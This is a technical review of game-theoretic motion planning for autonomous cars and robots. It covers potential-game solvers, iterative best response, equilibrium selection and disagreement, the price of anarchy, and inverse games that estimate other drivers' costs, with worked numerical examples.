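Kavuncu and colleagues simulated three vehicles crossing an intersection with a 5-second horizon, from 1,000 random starting positions. Potential iLQR took 14 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 8), and iLQGames took 89 milliseconds (standard deviation 50). The gap should widen with more vehicles, because doubling their number multiplies the work per iteration by about 8 for Potential iLQR and 64 for iLQGames. The comparison slightly favours Potential iLQR, since iLQGames solves the harder problem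 of computing approximate feedback rules. Like iLQGames, Potential iLQR penalises closeness between vehicles but does not forbid it.

In a hardware test, two small quadcopters started 1.8 metres apart and swapped places, changing altitude to pass each other. The planner planned 1 second ahead and updated 20 times per second. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopters' positions, and one computer planned for both.

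Planning for all agents at once still becomes slow when there are many of them. In *Distributed Potential iLQR* (Williams, Chen and Mehr, 2023), each agent plans only for itself and its neighbours. Two agents are neighbours if their predicted paths come within a set distance at any point in the next 4 seconds. Each agent minimises a potential function covering this neighbourhood, executes its own part of the solution and sends its new plan to the others.

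The agents' plans may be inconsistent with each other. If agent 2 is a neighbour of agents 1 and 4, but agents 1 and 4 are far apart, agent 1's forecast of agent 2 ignores agent 4, even if agent 2 is about to swerve around agent 4. The local potential that Williams and colleagues write out also omits collisions between two of an agent's neighbours, so agent 1 may forecast that they will pass through each other. Frequent replanning reduces the resulting errors, but Williams and colleagues have no proof that the combined plans are close to an equilibrium, and they call the interaction between the small problems an open question.

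They compared the centralised and distributed planners from 30 random starts, using three motion models. The distributed planner was consistently faster, by a margin that grew with the number of agents. They then gave both planners a fixed time per step and measured how far the agents ended up from their goals. With few agents the results were similar. From about six agents on, the centralised planner's results became erratic, while the distributed planner's stayed consistent and its agents usually ended up closer to their goals. The distributed planner, running on a laptop, also guided five quadcopters through two crossings. Its behaviour depended noticeably on the cost weights.

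This method is better suited to robots that share their plans than to cars among human drivers, who don't send their planned trajectories. A single car could still use the neighbourhood rule to leave distant traffic out of its game.

### Correcting for the opposed part

A planner can use the potential for speed without pretending that the game is a pure potential game. The algorithm in *PDO-Split*, from September 2026, works on the Newton system that ALGAMES solves, $H\,\delta = -G$, with errors $G$ and slopes $H$. In a potential game $H$ is symmetric, meaning that its entries mirror each other across the diagonal. Any other $H$ splits into two parts:

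$$H = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(H + H^{\top}), \qquad A = \tfrac12(H - H^{\top})$$

$S$ represents the players' aligned interests and $A$ their opposed ones. In a zero-sum game without constraints in which the cost is a product of the two players' moves, $S$ is zero. PDO-Split first solves the system with $S$ alone, then repeatedly corrects the answer for $A$:

$$S\,\delta_{\text{new}} = -G - A\,\delta_{\text{old}}$$

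Suppose car 2 cares twice as much about the shortfall as car 1, so that $J_2 = b^2 + 2s^2$. Then

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 4 & 6 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 6 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The exact equilibrium is $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$. Starting from zero, the corrections run as follows.

| Round | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
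| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.498 |

The first solution is inaccurate, but every two rounds of correction shrink the error by a factor of 15. The method is faster because $S$ stays the same throughout these rounds, so the solver factors it only once per Newton step and each correction needs just quick substitutions. $S$ is also symmetric, so factoring it takes less computation than factoring a general matrix.

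The rate of convergence depends on the spectral radius of $S^{-1}A$, which is roughly the factor by which each round scales the error in the long run. It is 0.26 in the example. If it is below 1, the corrections converge to the exact Newton step, so PDO-Split searches for an equilibrium of the original game rather than a simplified one. Convergence is not guaranteed if it is 1 or above. Even when the corrections converge, PDO-Split can stop at a saddle point, like other Newton solvers.

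The measured ratio averaged $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ in a highway merging game and $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ in a racing game, both far below 1. *PDO-Split* gives the difference as two orders of magnitude, but the two numbers differ by a factor of about 5,000, so one of them may be a misprint. With either value, the solution with $S$ alone is nearly exact.

These ratios come from cost functions that researchers wrote, so they may not carry over to real drivers. The merging game included a small reward for staying ahead of the others. If that reward is proportional to the lead, it adds nothing to $A$, for the reason given above. The ratio also depends on the scale of each player's cost. Halving car 2's cost in the example leaves its best replies unchanged but makes $H$ symmetric, so the ratio drops from 0.26 to zero.

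In trials with eight miniature race cars, the solver planned 20 steps ahead for all of them in under 200 milliseconds, and the cars overtook and blocked one another without colliding. The solver was slower in the simulated benchmarks, where the cars started closer together, so it may take longer than 200 milliseconds in a dense merge.

### Spreading the work over time steps

A planner that replans every quarter of a second solves almost the same game each time, so it can spread the work over successive steps. In *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, Liu and Liu (2026) present a planner that shifts the previous plan forward by one step, improves it with two or three Newton iterations and executes the first action, even if the solver has not converged. A variant called the Newton-Kantorovich method saves more time by computing the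 matrix of curvatures once per time step and reusing it.

They simulated five cars crossing an intersection, planning ten steps over 2.4 seconds, and compared two fast methods with a slow global solver. Both took much less time than the solver. Their plans were accurate while the cars were far apart, but the errors rose sharply around the middle of the intersection, where the game changes quickly from one step to the next. Plain Newton iterations were generally more accurate there than the variant.

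The method is therefore least accurate when cars are closest. Some of the measured error could come from the fast solver following another equally valid equilibrium, which would be harmless if the other cars followed it too. Starting from the previous plan also brings back the closing-gap problem that Zhang and Tsiotras avoided. Liu and Liu measured errors in the planned controls, and small control errors do not guarantee a safe distance between cars.

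### Taking turns

Liu and Liu also tested their iterations without a shared potential, using iterative best response. Every car starts with some plan. Car 1 optimises its plan with the others held fixed, then car 2 does the same against car 1's new plan, and so on. The cycle repeats after the last car until the plans stop changing.

In the penalty game, car 1's best reply is $a = (1-b)/2$, and car 2's is $b = (1-a)/2$. If car 2 starts at zero, the replies are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.344 and so on, each halving the distance to 1/3. A predict-then-plan car would stop at the first reply, while iterative best response goes on to compute how car 2 would respond.

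Each reply is an ordinary single-vehicle problem, so any existing planner can compute it. Ignoring collision checks, the work per sweep grows roughly in proportion to the number of cars. The work for one round on the joint potential problem grows with the cube of that number. For six cars, a sweep takes about 1/36 of the work of one round on the joint problem. Liu and Liu's planner needed about 2.5 sweeps per time step.

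The convergence theory is weaker. In a potential game, every exact best reply lowers $\Phi$ or leaves it unchanged, so $\Phi$ must converge. In other games the replies can cycle, which the next section discusses. Computing the replies with a local solver adds further doubt. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov et al., 2025) points out that one iterative racing planner satisfies only necessary conditions for an equilibrium, because the problems it solves are not convex.

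Hard constraints cause a different difficulty, even in a potential game. With the constraint $a + b \ge 1$, every split that exactly closes the gap is an equilibrium, so the procedure stops at the first one it reaches. If car 2 starts at zero and car 1 plans first, car 1 closes the whole gap and the potential is 1. An even split would lower the potential to 1/2, but both cars would have to change their plans together to reach it, and the procedure changes only one plan at a time. The car that plans first therefore has to make up whatever the others' starting guesses leave uncovered.

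### Choosing gaps and lanes

The quality of a best reply depends on the solver that computes it, and a local solver will not switch from going behind a car to going ahead of it. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the local solver with a search over gaps.

With the other cars' plans fixed, each lane at each moment divides into occupied and free stretches. Each free stretch becomes a node in a graph. An edge connects two nodes at successive moments if the car could get from one to the other within its acceleration limits, either staying in its lane or moving to an adjacent one. A path through the graph is a manoeuvre, such as waiting for two cars to pass and then changing lanes. Finding the best speeds along any one path is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global one. Researchers call this structure a graph of convex sets.

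Choosing the best path is hard in general, because each connection is either used or not. Käfer and colleagues relax this by letting the solver combine fractions of several paths. If the solution is a single whole path, it is the best reply over all manoeuvres in the graph. This happened consistently in their simulations, but in special cases the relaxation can be arbitrarily far off.

Their cars affect one another only through safety rules, so the sum of all costs is a potential. Käfer and colleagues state that if every reply costs at most $\bar\epsilon$ more than the best one, then in the limit no car can gain more than $\bar\epsilon$ by changing its plan alone. Whenever a car could gain more than that, its update lowers the potential, and the potential cannot fall forever. The argument has a gap when replies are inexact, because a car that already has its best plan might receive one that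 costs up to $\bar\epsilon$ more, which raises the potential. A planner can prevent this by keeping the old plan whenever the new one is worse. Käfer and colleagues also note that the result can depend on the starting plans and on the order in which the cars update, as it does in the two-car game.

In Käfer and colleagues' main scenario, two cars merged from an ending lane into a three-lane highway with four other cars. The plan covered 9 seconds. The procedure settled after two sweeps and took 297 seconds on a laptop, or about 25 seconds per reply. In 100 random games with four cars, the potential fell from each sweep to the next. The model treats a lane change as a jump between lanes, without steering. Much of the computation rebuilds graphs that have hardly changed. Käfer and colleagues propose reusing these graphs, but the method would have to become hundreds of times faster to run in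 a car.

Engle and colleagues search over all the vehicles' plans at once and use best replies only as a check. Before the vehicles start driving, a computer builds a graph of 1-second motions for each one, consistent with a model of steering and speed. An outer search then extends joint plans step by step, always continuing with the most promising one under a global objective that the user chooses. For each joint plan, an inner search checks whether any vehicle could have reached the same state in the same time at a lower cost to itself. If so, the outer search discards the plan and all its extensions.

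Discarding a partial plan that fails the check is safe because costs add up over time. If a vehicle can reach the halfway point at lower cost, it can do so and then continue as before, so the full plan cannot be an equilibrium either. The search therefore returns the plan with the lowest global cost among those that pass the check.

The check is weaker than the Nash equilibrium condition, however, because it considers only alternatives that end in the same state. A car that plans to finish behind another would often prefer to finish ahead, but the inner search never considers that option. The cost function used in the tests weakens the check further. A vehicle's cost is one unit per step plus a penalty for coming close to others, and that penalty was zero in the intersection and racetrack tests. Any two plans of equal length then have the same cost, so the inner search cannot find a better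 one. The global objective alone determines which vehicle goes first, and in the intersection test that was the vehicle with the larger weight.

With the penalty on, changing the weights produced four different outcomes in a three-vehicle highway merge, from an aggressive merge between two cars to one delayed far longer than necessary. The next section describes a separate test in which vehicles that followed different equilibria usually collided.

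On a two-lane road with a goal 7 metres away, the search took 0.03 seconds for two vehicles and 10.7 seconds for three. On a racetrack with a goal 15 metres away, it took 0.25 seconds for two and 526 seconds for three. The vehicles were scale models 70 centimetres long. These times exclude computing the graphs. The graph for an overtaking scenario took several hours to compute, but the planner can reuse it.

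*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) combines a discrete search with a potential game. The planner first lists the ways each robot could pass the others, on the left or on the right. In one example, five robots had 270 joint combinations. The planner ranks these with a quick score for length, smoothness and crowding, then solves a potential game only for the best few, with constraints that keep each robot on its chosen side. It picks the result with the lowest objective value, including a penalty for changing sides that discourages the robots from switching back and forth.

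The ranking worked well with few robots. In 100 simulated games of each size, the solution with the lowest objective value was always among the first 3 combinations for three robots, the first 8 for four and the first 22 for five. In 100 three-robot simulations, the robots finished in 16.1 seconds, compared with 17.7 for an ordinary potential game, and kept further apart, but their paths were about 3% longer.

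The ordinary game was also fragile when someone violated its assumptions. In a trial with two wheeled robots and a person who walked unpredictably, its solver crashed, while the guided planner found another route. With the faster of two solvers, planning took 22 milliseconds per step for three robots and 168 for five. For six robots, the mean rose to 1,144 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2,046, which is too slow for real-time use.

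### Learning the potential in advance

The methods described so far do most of their computation while the vehicle is moving. Some newer methods do the heavy computation offline, as Fisac and colleagues did for a coarse highway game, but use a learned function instead of a precomputed table.

Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024), in *α-RACER*, apply this to races between three cars. Each car follows the fastest line around the track, modified by five numbers. One sets how tightly the car tracks the line, one scales its speed, and three shape how it swerves to overtake or block. The game is over these five numbers, so the method looks for an equilibrium in them rather than over all possible trajectories. As in ordinary predict-then-plan driving, a conventional short-horizon controller then follows the modified line, assuming that the cars directly ahead and behind will hold their speed and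 lateral position.

Racing is not an exact potential game, so Kalaria and colleagues learn an approximate one from simulated races. Let $V_i$ be car $i$'s long-run value, which it tries to maximise. A function $\Phi$ is an $\alpha$-potential if, whenever one car changes its numbers, the change in that car's value differs from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. At a maximum of $\Phi$, no car can raise $\Phi$ by changing only its own numbers, so it can gain at most $\alpha$ by doing so. During the race, each car observes the current state and picks the numbers that maximise the learned function at that state.

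This approach has some of the features that exact potential games lack. The values cover the whole race, discounted over time, instead of a few seconds. The cars' strategies respond to the state, and a car's reward is its progress relative to its rivals. The model also includes the tyre forces that matter at high speed. However, the equilibrium holds only among driving styles that five numbers can describe, and its accuracy is limited by how well the learned function fits.

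In simulation, the method usually beat opponents that used iterative best response or self-play reinforcement learning. The simulator penalized near-collisions by cutting the front car's speed to a half and the rear car's to a third. This is a reasonable way to represent lost time in a race, but it does not model a crash on a road.

*Model predictive control* can also use learned game outcomes directly. *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) encodes the results of two-car games in a neural network, which then guides one car's short-horizon optimisation. The car gets some of the foresight of an equilibrium without solving a game while driving. The method covers only two agents, and it is an open question whether it would transfer to a racetrack or intersection with an unfamiliar layout.

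## When a game has several equilibria, or none

Each solver described so far returns one equilibrium, but a traffic game often has several, as the hallway clusters and the games with shared collision constraints showed. Another driver may be acting on a different equilibrium from the one the solver returned.

### Two cars and one gap

In a simplified merge, each car makes one choice, either to go for the gap or to yield. The table gives the cost to car 1, then to car 2.

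| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| Car 1 yields | 2, 0 | 5, 5 |

A crash gives each car a penalty of 100. A car that yields while the other goes gets a penalty of 2. If both yield, each gets a penalty of 5, because they have lost time and still have to settle who goes first. Each car does best to yield when the other goes and to go when the other yields. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which each car chooses one action with certainty. Car 1 goes first in one and car 2 in the other.

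There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the cars choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose car 2 goes with probability $p$. Car 1 is willing to randomise only if both of its actions have the same expected cost:

$$100p = 2p + 5(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{5}{103} \approx 0.049$$

By symmetry, car 1 also goes with probability 5/103. Neither car can do better by changing its own probability, but both cars yield in 91% of encounters, and they crash in about one encounter in 424. Each car's average cost is 4.9, while even the car that yields in a pure equilibrium has a cost of only 2.

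The same number is also a threshold for a car that is unsure what the other will do. It should go only if the other car's probability of going is below 5/103, which means being more than 95% sure that the other will yield.

If each car computes a pure equilibrium on its own, the two cars may choose different ones. They crash if each plans for the equilibrium in which it goes first, and both wait if each plans for the one in which it yields. In both cases, each car's plan is a best reply to a plan that the other car is not following. If each car picks one of the two equilibria by its own coin toss, they disagree half the time, and the average cost per car is 26.75.

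The same choice appears in games with realistic motion. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, solved a game between two players whose paths cross, starting the solver from many random guesses. The solutions fell into two groups, one for each order of passing. Whoever passed first had a slightly lower cost, so neither group was better for both players.

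Letting the cars respond to each other's plans does not always lead to an equilibrium. If both plan to go and both respond to the other's last plan at the same time, both switch to yielding, then both switch back to going, and so on. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes the same cycle in an overtaking example. In the merge, the cycle ends if the cars take turns updating their plans, because once one car has switched, the other has no reason to.

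### The blocker and the overtaker

Taking turns does not help when one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. For example, a leading race car wants to cover whichever side its rival tries to pass on. If the rival goes left, the leader covers the left. The rival then switches to the right, the leader follows, and the rival switches back to the left. In each of the four combinations of sides, one car wants to switch, so no pure equilibrium exists and iterative best response never stops.

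John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. If the two sides are equally good, each car picks each side half the time. Suppose instead that the overtaker gains 2 by getting past on the inside and 1 by getting past on the outside, and that the blocker loses the same amount. In equilibrium the blocker covers the inside two times in three, and the overtaker tries the inside only one time in three, even though it is worth more. The overtaker gains 2/3 on average. An overtaker who always went for the inside would gain nothing against a blocker who knew it.

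Whether a racing game lacks a pure equilibrium depends on what happens to the blocker when both cars choose the same side. In the example above, only the overtaker loses. In Liniger and Lygeros's blocking game, the cars collide and both lose. Each car in their game chooses from a finite list of trajectories, and its payoff is its progress along the track plus a bonus for being ahead at the end. Liniger and Lygeros prove that this game has a pure equilibrium whenever at least one pair of trajectories avoids a collision.

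A Nash equilibrium often involves no blocking. In Liniger and Lygeros's worked example, the leader can swerve slightly to keep the follower behind. But if the follower has given up on passing, the leader would rather drive straight, which lets the follower pass. Blocking is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and it appears only when the leader commits first and the follower sees the commitment. Liniger and Lygeros call the Nash equilibrium unique, but their payoffs give two, and the follower passes in both.

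A vehicle has far more than two trajectories to choose from, so its mixed strategy is a probability distribution over whole trajectories. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) studies how to learn such distributions. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025), each agent has a nominal distribution, which describes how it would move if no other agents were present. An agent's cost is its expected cost from meeting the others plus a penalty for departing from its nominal distribution. The solver samples trajectories for every agent and weights them equally. The agents then take turns reducing the weights of their own trajectories that would have a high cost against the others' current mixtures.

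As an example with invented numbers, suppose two robots approach each other, and each incurs a cost of 2 if they meet on the same side. Robot 2 would use the north side 60% of the time if it were alone, and robot 1 has no preference. Robot 1 multiplies the weight of each side by $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is its expected cost there. North has an expected cost of 1.2 and south 0.8, so robot 1's probability of going north falls from 50% to 40%. Robot 2 then updates its probabilities in the same way, and its probability of going north rises from 60% to 69%. Robot 2's slight initial preference thus grows until the robots tend to use different sides.

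Sun, Trautman and Murphey learned the nominal distributions and the cost of meeting from fewer than 100 demonstrations. They tested the method in simulation on a robot whose path crossed those of four other agents at a single point. The method's safety and cost were comparable to those of a planner that knew the true game.

On the road, a mixed strategy is more useful for predicting what people may do than for choosing manoeuvres at random. Allowing mixed strategies does not remove the problem of choosing an equilibrium, because a game can still have several.

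### What happens when cars disagree

Two groups of researchers have made simulated vehicles plan for different equilibria on purpose, with very different results.

| | Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Engle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the disagreement | Very different starting guesses | Each vehicle picks the equilibrium that is best for itself |
| Scenes | A two-car ramp merge, 100 random starts | Merging, overtaking and track driving |
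| Replanning | Fast and continual | None, or once per 1-second step |
| What they counted | Differing predictions | Collisions |
| Result | About a third of pairs disagreed at first, later 2 in 100 | Collisions in most cases without replanning, and in almost all scenarios with it |

In the ramp merge, each car ran ALGAMES independently. In one run, each car initially planned to let the other go first, but by 0.2 seconds both had settled on the solution in which the car on the ramp led. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that one equilibrium can disappear as the cars move, for instance because it would now require a car to brake harder than it can or to leave the road. Both solvers then find the remaining equilibrium.

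In the runs that failed, each car's solution stayed nearly constant. ALGAMES tends to converge to the equilibrium closest to its starting guess. This usually helps, because it keeps a car from wavering between going ahead and going behind. But if the cars have settled on different equilibria, it also keeps them in disagreement as long as both equilibria exist.

Engle and colleagues first had each vehicle follow its part of a different equilibrium without replanning, and most of these cases ended in a collision. They then let every vehicle solve the game again at each step, using the others' latest positions, and choose the equilibrium with the lowest cost to itself. The vehicles still collided in almost all scenarios. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as two cars that started far apart on a track.

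The difference most likely comes from what caused the disagreement. In the ramp merge, the cause was the starting guesses, which had no further effect after the start. In the nested-search tests, the selection rule caused the disagreement again at every replanning step. If two vehicles each choose the equilibrium that is best for themselves, both go, as in the top left cell of the merging table. If the mismatch makes both cars yield, as in the ALGAMES example, they have time to resolve it.

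Timing probably matters too. The ALGAMES example resolved in a fifth of the time that the nested-search vehicles took to complete one step, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres in one second. The scenes also differed, with several of the nested-search scenarios involving three vehicles in tight manoeuvres, including a pass through an oncoming lane.

The two tests also measured different things. Two cars can plan for different equilibria without colliding, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues did not report how many mismatched pairs collided. Engle and colleagues report "almost all" without giving counts. Neither test included a human driver. Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria could explain accidents in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed, which made up about 13% of road accidents in one American report. This is speculative, since a driver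 can misjudge speed without being confused about who should go first.

### Inferring the other driver's choice

A car can infer which equilibrium the others are following by watching how they move. The method that Peters and colleagues proposed in 2020 first solves the game from many random starting guesses to get a set of candidate equilibria. Each candidate predicts where everyone will be at the next moment. After observing the actual positions, the car gives more weight to the candidates that predicted them well, merges candidates that have become the same, and follows its own part of the most likely one.

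Suppose the candidates "car 2 goes" and "car 2 yields" start out equally likely and predict positions half a metre apart. Suppose also that prediction errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of a metre. If car 2 appears exactly where the yielding candidate placed it, Bayes's rule raises the probability of yielding from 50% to 88%. A second such observation raises it to 98%, which is high enough to justify going, given the costs in the merging table.

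Peters and colleagues compared this planner, which infers the equilibrium the other players are following, with one that kept to a randomly chosen equilibrium, in 100 simulated encounters among three players. The inferring planner predicted the others' paths better in the middle of the 10-second horizon, when the players sort out who passes first. Costs fell for all three players, including the two that made no inference. With five players, the robot's own cost fell even more, because a random choice is less likely to match the others' equilibrium when there are more equilibria.

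The planner is fast with three players but slow with five. With three, updating a candidate took just under 2 milliseconds, so 50 candidates fitted into the planner's time step of a tenth of a second. With five, the planner used 150 candidates, and a step took 3.2 seconds on average on a single processor thread.

The simulated humans followed an equilibrium of the same game that the robot was solving, so the test shows that the inference works when the model is right. Peters and colleagues had not yet tried it on people. The method also assumes that the humans have already agreed among themselves and that only the robot has to adapt. Two robots using it might each wait for the other to take the lead. The robot can also never infer an equilibrium that none of the random guesses leads to.

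Acting on the most likely equilibrium can also be reckless. If a car is 60% sure that the other will yield, the most likely equilibrium has the first car going. With the costs in the merging table, going has an expected cost of 40, compared with 3.8 for yielding. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the probabilities of all the equilibria would be better.

*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) instead describes a planner that prepares for several equilibria at once. The planner simulates every combination of a few manoeuvres per car to build a table like the one above, then finds the Nash equilibria and the Stackelberg solutions with either side leading. Its planned trajectory starts as a single path and later splits into branches, one for each way the other driver might behave. Only the shared part has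 to be safe against all of these behaviours, so the car can drive less cautiously than if the whole plan had to be. For example, a merging car might draw level with a gap and commit only once the driver behind the gap has shown whether they will slow down.

The weak point is the timing of the split, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the other driver's decision is known from then on. If the plan splits too early, it relies on information the car will not have, and if it splits too late, it loses most of its advantage. They tested the planner in simulations based on INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic.

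### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Liniger and Lygeros have the cars agree on "rules of the road" before the race. When there are several equilibria, both cars choose the one that is best for the car in front. In their example, both cars prefer the faster middle line but collide if they both take it. With the rule, the front car takes the middle line and the other goes around.

The rule also makes the game much easier to solve. They prove that if the follower has a collision-free reply to the leader's favourite trajectory, the equilibrium is for the leader to drive that trajectory and the follower to make its best reply, so the computer no longer has to check every pair of trajectories for collisions. In 500 simulated races, this reduced the average time for collision checks from 337 milliseconds to 1.2. The slowest check in the full game took 110 seconds.

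The leader's preferred trajectory does not always leave the follower a safe response. Leaders who drove it anyway had a slightly higher collision rate than leaders who took collisions into account (0.54% against 0.46%), and the number of overtakes fell from 857 to 113. The rule also works only if both cars agree on who is in front, which is least clear when they are side by side, as they often are in a merge. Liniger and Lygeros note that the roles can swap from one solution to the next.

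Another rule is to choose the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. Engle and colleagues build this into their search and argue that, under mild conditions, the best equilibrium is unique, so vehicles with the same objective all find it. The rule can't decide between the two pure equilibria in the merging table, since both have a total cost of 2. If car 1 is a loaded lorry and its cost of yielding is 4 instead of 2, the lorry goes first. But the cars must then agree on the lorry's cost of yielding, measured on a scale that is comparable between drivers. When the totals are close, small differences in the cars' estimates could lead them to choose different equilibria.

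A vehicle that does badly under a common objective may also refuse to follow it. For competitive settings, Engle and colleagues suggest a mediator who draws a recommendation at random and tells each player only its own part, an arrangement known as a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light comes close to this. If a signal sends each car first half the time in the merging game, each car's average cost is 1. Neither gains by disobeying, because a car that sees red expects the other to go. In the mixed equilibrium, which has no signal, each car's average cost is almost five times as high.

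### Who passes on which side

Vehicles do not have to agree on every detail of a trajectory. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend smoothly into the other without touching an obstacle. Passing a pedestrian on the left is therefore in a different class from passing on the right, but the width of the margin does not affect the class. For two cars in a merge, the classes are "ahead" and "behind".

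The number of ways players can agree to pass each other grows quickly with the number of players. Three players form three pairs, and if each pair can pass in two ways, there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Five players form ten pairs, which allows up to 1,024 combinations. Peters and colleagues found eight groups of equilibria for three players. In six, the players passed through the middle one after another, with a different order in each group. In the other two, all three circled the middle, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and these solutions had the lowest costs for every player.

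Imran and colleagues' planner lists these classes, so it does not depend on random guesses to find them. But other vehicles would have to rank the classes the same way to make the same choice. Like ALGAMES's bias toward its previous plan, the planner's penalty for changing sides makes a vehicle's intention easier to read but can prolong a disagreement.

### How costly a bad equilibrium can be

Even if the cars settle on one equilibrium, it may be a bad one. Liniger and Lygeros give an extreme case in which a crash is an equilibrium. Each car's trajectory collides with every trajectory the other could take without leaving the track, so neither can avoid the crash by changing only its own plan. There is a better equilibrium without a collision, but the cars can reach it only if both change their plans.

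Economists measure such losses with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any set of plans achieves. In the penalty game from earlier sections, where two cars share a shortfall in spacing, the equilibrium costs each car about 0.22 and the best joint plan costs each car 0.20, so the ratio is about 1.11.

*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper limit on this ratio for a class of driving games. It divides the road into small cells, with a separate copy of each cell for every time step. Every trajectory uses a set of cells, and a cell's cost to each user rises with the number of cars using it. To represent the discomfort of driving close together, each car also occupies larger discs of cells around itself, so two cars can share cells without touching. Each driver has a separate personal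 cost for time and effort. Economists already had limits for such games, known as congestion games, and the paper tightens them by including the personal costs.

The result depends on two quantities. One is how steeply the cost of a cell rises with the number of cars in it. The other, $\alpha^*$, is the largest number for which every driver's personal cost is at least $\alpha^*$ times the cost of being close to others, at every equilibrium and at the best joint plan. If the cost of a cell rises in proportion to the number of cars, as in most proximity penalties, the formula reduces to

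$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{5 + 3\alpha^*}{2 + 3\alpha^*}$$

With no personal costs, the total cost of the worst equilibrium is at most 2.5 times that of the best joint plan. If personal costs are always at least as large as proximity costs, this bound falls to 1.6, and it approaches 1 as proximity matters less. If drivers are more sensitive to crowding, so that the cost of a cell rises with the square of the number of cars, the bound without personal costs rises to about 9.6.

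Zanardi and colleagues also trained simulated drivers by trial and error at an intersection and in a merge, with two to four cars. When each car learned for itself, training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars crossed in different orders. They compared the worst of these with the best result, taken from a single controller for all cars, and found ratios from 1.16 to 1.41. These figures probably understate the price of anarchy, because each rests on only five to ten training runs, which may have missed the worst equilibria.

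The limit covers only pure equilibria in which every car fixes its whole trajectory at the start, whereas the trained drivers reacted as they drove. It also applies only when all the cars follow the same equilibrium. In the merging table, both pure equilibria have a total cost of 2, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1. But if both cars plan to go first, they incur a cost of 200.

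## Estimating what other drivers want

All the solvers described so far need every driver's cost function, but a car cannot observe other drivers' cost functions directly. Even the method that Peters and colleagues proposed for inferring which equilibrium the others are following takes the costs as given. A car therefore has to estimate the costs from the other drivers' motion, by looking for the costs whose equilibrium best matches what it has observed. Researchers call this an inverse game.

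### Reading a weight from a manoeuvre

Take again the two cars that are 1 metre short of a comfortable spacing. Car 1's cost is $a^2 + s^2$, and car 2's is $b^2 + w s^2$, where $w$ is the weight that its driver puts on closeness relative to effort. Car 1 wants to know $w$. In the open-loop equilibrium $a = s$ and $b = ws$, and since $a$, $b$ and $s$ add up to 1,

$$b = \frac{w}{2 + w}, \qquad w = \frac{2b}{1-b}$$

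If car 2 moves over by a third of a metre, its weight is 1. If it moves over by half a metre, its weight is 2.

The same measurement error changes the estimate more when $w$ is large. For a driver with $w = 2$, measuring the sideways movement as 5 centimetres too large raises the estimate to 2.4. A driver with $w = 20$ moves over by 0.91 metres, and an error of 5 centimetres either way puts the estimate anywhere from 12 to 47. This does little harm in the same encounter, because drivers with weights of 12 and 47 move over by similar amounts, but it can do harm if the car uses the estimate in a different situation. If the two cars already have enough space, neither has to move, so any value of $w$ fits what the car observes.

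With more unknowns the search needs a computer. Write $\theta$ for the unknown weights, $y$ for the observed motion and $\mathcal{T}(\theta)$ for the equilibrium that a solver finds with those weights. If measurement errors follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere, the most likely weights solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lVert y - h(\mathcal{T}(\theta)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ picks out the quantities that the sensors measure, such as positions. The solution is the maximum likelihood estimate. The unknown can also be a goal, such as the lane a driver is heading for.

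### Differentiating an equilibrium

To improve a guess, the search has to know how the equilibrium moves when $\theta$ changes. The shortcut that Sadigh and colleagues used for one human's response also works for a whole game. Write the equilibrium conditions of all the players as $F(v, \theta) = 0$, where $v$ stacks all the plans and multipliers. When $\theta$ changes a little, $v$ has to change so that $F$ stays at zero, which gives a linear system:

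$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\,\frac{dv}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

In the toy game at $w = 2$, the system is $2\,da + db = 0$ and $2\,da + 3\,db = \tfrac14\,dw$, which gives $db = \tfrac18\,dw$ and $da = -\tfrac1{16}\,dw$. If car 2 is slightly more cautious, it therefore moves over more and car 1 moves over less. Suppose car 2 has moved over by half a metre and the search starts from $w = 1$. Following these slopes, the search updates its estimate of $w$ to 1.75, then 1.98, then 2.00.

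The shortcut takes little extra time because the solver has already found $v$. It needs care when a collision constraint is on the verge of binding, because the equilibrium may then respond differently to an increase in $\theta$ than to a decrease.

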